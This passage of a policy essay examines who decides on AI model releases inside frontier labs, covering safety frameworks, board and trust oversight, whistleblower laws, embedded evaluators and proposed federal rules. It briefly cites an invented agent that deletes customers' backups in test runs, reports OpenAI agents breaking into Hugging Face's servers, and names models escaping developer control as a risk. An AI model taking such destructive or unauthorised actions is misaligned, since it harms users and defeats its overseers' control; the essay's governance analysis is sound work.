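Naming an accountable executive could make it easier for engineers to hand off responsibility. Bandura argues that people give up responsibility most readily when a legitimate authority openly accepts it, as an executive does by signing a statement of responsibilities. Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment also suggests this effect, because people mostly punished whoever made the final choice. An engineer who knows that a vice president will take the blame has less reason to raise a safety concern again.

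Defenders of the idea reply that the vice president, now personally responsible, will ask for the memo. Jesse Moore, who headed NASA's space flight office, never learned that Thiokol had objected to launching Challenger. If he had expected to answer personally for the O-rings, he would have had a strong reason to ask what the engineers thought.

Both effects could be real, and which matters more depends on their size. Suppose engineers volunteer 80% of bad test results when nobody in particular is accountable, but only 60% when an executive is. The executive would have to uncover half of the remaining 40% to get back to 80%. That seems achievable for results in a standard report, where the executive knows what to ask for. It is much harder for an unexpected result from a test that the safety framework doesn't mention, like the one on backups.

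The executive might also prefer not to know about dangers, as Bandura observed of people in authority. An executive who is liable only for known dangers has a reason not to ask about others. The British regime reduces this problem by penalising managers who fail to take reasonable steps, which can include failing to find out about a danger. A lab that only listed a vice president's name in the risk register would get the disadvantage of naming someone without this benefit.

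A veto gives an engineer a responsibility that can't be handed to a manager, but only if nobody else can sign instead. Otherwise, the company can get the signature from a more willing colleague, and will know whom to ask next time. When McDonald refused to sign the recommendation to launch Challenger, Kilminster signed it.

Vetoes also block many safe releases if too many people hold them, as with the 40 engineers who would together block 87%. A single office that wrongly objected to one safe release in 20 would block only 5%. But its staff would need protection from the pressures that Boeing's unit members described, and managers could start leaving responsibility for safety to engineers. A product manager who hears that engineering has approved a model may stop thinking about what the model could delete.

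NASA's rule for risks to human life requires both the technical authority and the manager to agree, each to something different. The invented lab could easily copy this. The engineer would sign the statement that the agent deleted backups in 3 of 200 runs, and the manager would sign the decision to ship at that rate. If the next build failed in 30 of 200 runs, the manager's approval would no longer cover it, and the engineer would have to sign a statement of the new rate before anyone could ship.

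## Who decides on safety inside AI labs, and what the law adds

Frontier labs state in their safety frameworks who decides whether a model is safe enough to train or release. Twelve AI companies have published a framework since the 2024 summit in Seoul. Under most of these frameworks, the chief executive keeps a lot of discretion over the final decision, so the person responsible for revenue also decides how much danger is tolerable.

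*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the risk-management organisation SaferAI, assessed all twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Each criterion was scored from 0 to 100%, and a firm promise earned more than a phrase like "may consider". Two other researchers checked the scores for consistency.

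Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. Low marks are unsurprising in a young industry measured against old ones, but the governance marks are harder to excuse, because a company that copied its competitors' best governance provisions would have scored 75%. The median for governance was 20%, and Google DeepMind got 12%. Banks and airlines have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so a lab that wants them can copy existing practice.

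### Who decides under the frameworks

The table describes the five labs' frameworks as they stood in 2025.

| | Who recommends | Who decides | Who else can stop a release | What happens to dissent | Can competitors' conduct loosen the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | The board, which has a safety committee | Staff can report concerns, but with no promise against retaliation | Yes |
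| Anthropic | Internal teams, with some outside feedback | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named, though the board and a trust receive the reports | Internal feedback goes to the trust with the decision, and staff can report breaches anonymously | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Unspecified "corporate governance bodies" | Not specified | Little or nothing promised | Yes |
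| Meta | Leaders from several disciplines, sometimes with outside experts | A leadership team | Nobody named | Little or nothing promised | Yes |
| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Protection for people who report breaches, including some reports to government | Unclear |

The last column matters most for handoffs. Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if another developer already had a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because its own model would then add little risk. OpenAI reserved a similar right but promised to announce any such change. Meta counted only dangers that its model would "uniquely enable". Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it might follow its own rules only if other developers adopted similar ones.

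The reasoning is sound for one lab, but if every lab applies it, each can relax because the others have, like the people in the mouse experiment who expected someone else in their group to agree to the killing. The reasoning also turns a question about the model into one about the market, which a product manager can claim to understand better than a tester does.

Labs have also loosened their frameworks by rewriting them. A draft of xAI's framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack tests. The final framework, published in August, had no such limits. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version of its policy, dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its changes. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a company changed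 its policy because it learned something or just because it wanted to ship.

### One release at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI's testers find that a new model can break into well-defended networks without help, and that the planned safeguards stop 97% of attempts to misuse it. Under the 2025 framework, staff would put the first finding in a Capabilities Report and the second in a Safeguards Report. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that judges how dangerous the model is and how much risk remains, and recommends what to do.

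OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it can do so without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

The finding is most likely to become a commercial choice when leadership decides whether blocking 97% of misuse attempts is enough. If 10,000 people a day tried to misuse the model, 300 would succeed. A leader might weigh that against the benefits to millions of legitimate customers. The decision could be reasonable, but nobody set the limit before the launch date was known. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

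The process makes it hard for the objection to disappear, because the testers' numbers are in a report and a leader who ships anyway has to overrule a specific recommendation. But the leader can still call the matter commercial, and the tester can still decide that the advisory group is now responsible for the outcome.

This process probably wouldn't cover the deleted backups in the invented case. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. An agent that destroys customers' files by mistake fits none of these categories, so the product manager's answer would be the only review.

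### The same release at Anthropic

Anthropic's 2025 policy also required a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, but both went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decided together after asking for feedback inside the company and sometimes outside it. Before the model's release, they sent the decision, the Safeguards Report and the feedback to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board.

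Sending the testers' feedback along with the decision is a safeguard. William Lucas, who ran the Marshall center, never learned how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed launching Challenger. A trustee who read the feedback would at least know that the testers had objected.

The weak point is the two people who decide, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The chief executive is responsible for both the company's income and its safety, so the tester's 97% can be treated as a business question without anyone saying so. Whether the officer counteracts this depends on the officer's role, and Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether that role was to make decisions or to challenge other people's. The officer approved training and release decisions, and someone who has approved a release is badly placed to criticise it afterwards. NASA avoids this problem by keeping its technical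 authorities outside the project.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic recently pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models and waited six weeks before starting to train the next one. They also report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe the companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. The six-week delay is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to wait than a promise would be, but management decides whether to delay and can refuse next time.

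### Promises to people who speak up

Stelling and colleagues also marked "speak-up culture", meaning what a company promises employees who report a problem.

| Company | Speak-up culture | Risk governance overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 49% |
| G42 | 90% | 38% |
| xAI | 75% | 16% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 35% |

Anthropic let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to a board member if the report concerned the officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI had a whistleblower policy but did not promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. That omission looks worse since the company dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta appear to have scored 10% or less.

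These scores are for written promises, and companies break those. xAI promised to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without the document that normally contains them. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati technology company, write its framework, then gave it 90% for speak-up culture. The researchers disclose this, but an outsider should probably discount the score.

xAI's marks show how little a reporting channel does by itself. It scored 75% for protecting people who speak up and 10% for explaining how it decides on a release, so an employee there may be safe to complain without knowing who could act on the complaint.

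Most of these channels are for reporting that the company has broken its own rules. The engineer with the backups has no breach to report, because the framework has no rule on backups. A channel can help an engineer who is afraid to speak up, but not one who has handed off responsibility and so has nothing they want to report.

### What the boards and trusts have done

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its board had a duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

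This is an imperfect test of whether a board can resist commercial pressure, though people often cite it as proof that one can't. According to OpenAI, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal found that concerns about product safety had not caused it. The case does show that commercial pressure can come from employees. Many of those who signed the threat were about to sell shares in the company, though they may also have been loyal to Altman or thought the board had behaved badly.

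Helen Toner, one of those directors, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, which would mean it had no chance to reverse the decision beforehand.

OpenAI formally strengthened the arrangement when it restructured in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that its Safety and Security Committee could halt a release, even if a leader had called the decision commercial. But the committee depends on that leader's staff for information, and its members don't watch the tests.

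Anthropic's trustees own no shares and have the right to elect a majority of the company's directors. They chose Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both are experienced executives who had not made careers in AI safety. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust's main influence is slow because it picks the people who supervise the chief executive but has no vote on a particular model. The trustees are one more group who may read the tester's objection.

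The other three labs have less than this. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors. Stelling and colleagues scored Google DeepMind 10% for oversight from outside the board, and Meta and xAI 0%.

### Whom the law protects

An employee whose superiors won't listen may want to tell the government. Until recently, few laws dealt with that situation in AI companies specifically.

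| | Status in December 2026 | Who gets protection | For reporting what |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Nobody in particular, so staff rely on the state's general whistleblower law | Under the general law, illegal acts or a substantial and specific danger to the public |
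| EU whistleblower directive | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill that Congress has not passed | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |

SB 53 has the most detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the state power to check their claims. Illinois and New York have since adopted similar frameworks.

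Under SB 53, a covered employee can take a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief directors on the reports every quarter. Where the law applies, these rules make it much harder for a concern to stop with the manager who dismissed it.

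The law applies narrowly. Its special protection covers people who work on risk, so a researcher in pretraining who notices something alarming may have to rely on other laws. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and only certain causes count, such as weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control. Even if all 21,000 backups lost during the two weeks in the invented case counted as one incident, each would have to be worth almost $48,000 to reach $1 billion.

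New York's general whistleblower law requires only a substantial and specific danger to the public, with no minimum number of deaths. An engineer in New York could therefore have better protection than one in San Francisco for reporting a smaller hazard, even though New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Lost files probably don't count as a danger to public health or safety in either state.

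EU law protects the widest range of people, and the European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. The law protects people who go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But most frontier labs are American, and a researcher employed in California would probably struggle to use European law to get their job back.

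US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who warn about serious dangers even when no law has been broken, and would stop employers from making them sign that protection away. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation has largely stalled. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House and Senate that Democrats will control.

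These measures make it easier for someone who already wants to speak up to do so. None of them requires an engineer to report anything, or offers a reward like the one Kim Gwang-ho received for reporting Hyundai.

### When breaking a safety policy breaks no law

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which academics wrote at the request of the state's governor, points out that an AI company can create a serious danger by violating its own safety policy without breaking any law. An employee who reports the violation may then have no protection.

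Suppose a lab's framework requires a test before release and a manager skips it to save a week. Before 2026, this was only a broken promise. The engineer could call it dishonest, but the manager could correctly reply that the company was free to change its own policy, so skipping the test was a business decision.

SB 53 narrows this gap by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its framework. Skipping the test may now be illegal, so an employee outside the risk team could probably also use California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. The EU has a comparable arrangement, in which a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework meeting certain standards.

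But it is still unclear what counts as a violation. If a company has promised that it "may consider" outside testing, it can briefly consider the idea, decide against it, and still comply. The law thus gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, since these are harder to violate.

The fine is also small. In the invented case, two more weeks of testing would cost $2 million, twice the maximum fine for one violation. If Tenbrunsel and Messick are right about weak penalties, a fine this small could do more harm than no fine. A public finding that a lab had broken its own safety rules might cost the lab much more than the fine, especially if it was trying to sell shares.

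### Evaluators inside the labs

In the past, external evaluators tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is still developing a model or using it internally. Apollo gives the example of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers, an incident that a test of the finished model couldn't have caught.

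In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside the labs with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic and other labs then signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR will publish its own risk assessments.

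Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic, which can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This is a clear advance on the 2025 frameworks, in which none of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic regards some commercial information, such as details of computing power and training, as too sensitive to publish. If it can have findings removed for that reason, a safety problem could again go unreported because someone classed it as commercial.

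Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. But it has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Members of Boeing's unit had a similar problem, though an evaluator with other clients can lose one and keep the rest.

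The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that any of this will work without the state. Amodei had compared METR to bank examiners. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that banks listen to examiners because the government can punish the banks severely, whereas METR can only publish. Apollo, which hopes to do this work itself, writes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a lab's decisions.

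Even so, embedded evaluators who can publish are useful. They can talk to employees directly, so an engineer whose manager has ended the discussion can tell them without having to find a lawyer or resign. Managers may also be slower to dismiss a result as a scheduling matter when an outsider who can write about it is present.

Engineers may leave safety to METR, as the data scientists whom Nahar and colleagues observed left bias to their governance team. Anthropic seems aware of this risk, and wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". That commits the company, but a tester who reads it may still assume that METR, Accenture or the Responsible Scaling Officer is checking the backups.

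### Giving the government power to block a model

On 30 November 2026, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing federal legislation with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace development as a whole. He considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

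The speed limit would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before it used a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic already runs a 14-day version, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. An engineer who needed two weeks to investigate a result would have them without asking a manager for a delay. But the wait restricts the lab's internal use of the model, so it would not have postponed Tuesday's release in the invented case.

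Amodei also wants the government to have authority to block training or a release. This is the only proposal that would take the final decision out of the company, so a leader could not settle the question by calling it a business matter. How often the government would use this authority depends on the conditions for using it.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce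 Department.

Under these terms the government has to show that the danger is imminent. Thiokol's engineers couldn't meet a similar burden of proof before the Challenger launch, and evidence about a new model will often be as thin as theirs. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs should instead prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability, VandeHei and Allen report. That is the better rule for a danger nobody has measured, though it would also delay many safe models.

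*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei's view, as part of his plan, that complying with the new law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness. This matters for handoffs because "the evaluators passed it" could otherwise become a way to disclaim responsibility, as "Risk accepted by product" is now. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on liability but thinks that even the best lab's safety practices are woefully inadequate.

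### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry's strongest companies are shaping the rules to suit themselves. He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a big lab with one family of models can absorb, but that they don't work for the many small, customised models businesses are now building.

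The arithmetic partly supports him. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a lab with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a startup with $40 million would spend 25%. A law can avoid this disparity by exempting small developers. SB 53 applies its strictest requirements only to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. But an exemption could leave out small models that worry safety advocates because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

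Sacks had earlier questioned the motives behind the debate. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". That is hard to reconcile with Coxon's accusation that Anthropic itself was gambling with people's lives.

Self-interest is a more serious objection than conspiracy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere but observes that Anthropic is winning the race he wants to slow. A company in the lead loses less from a speed limit than one trying to catch up. But Amodei insists on keeping liability and thinks states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and both positions go against his company's interest. The October draft is harder to defend because it would override some state laws and limit when the government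 could stop a model.

Sacks and Karpf distrust Amodei for the same reason, but Sacks wants fewer rules for everybody, while Karpf wants someone other than the industry to write them. If the worry is regulatory capture, Karpf's remedy fits better, because without new rules the companies whose motives Sacks questions will keep deciding on each release.
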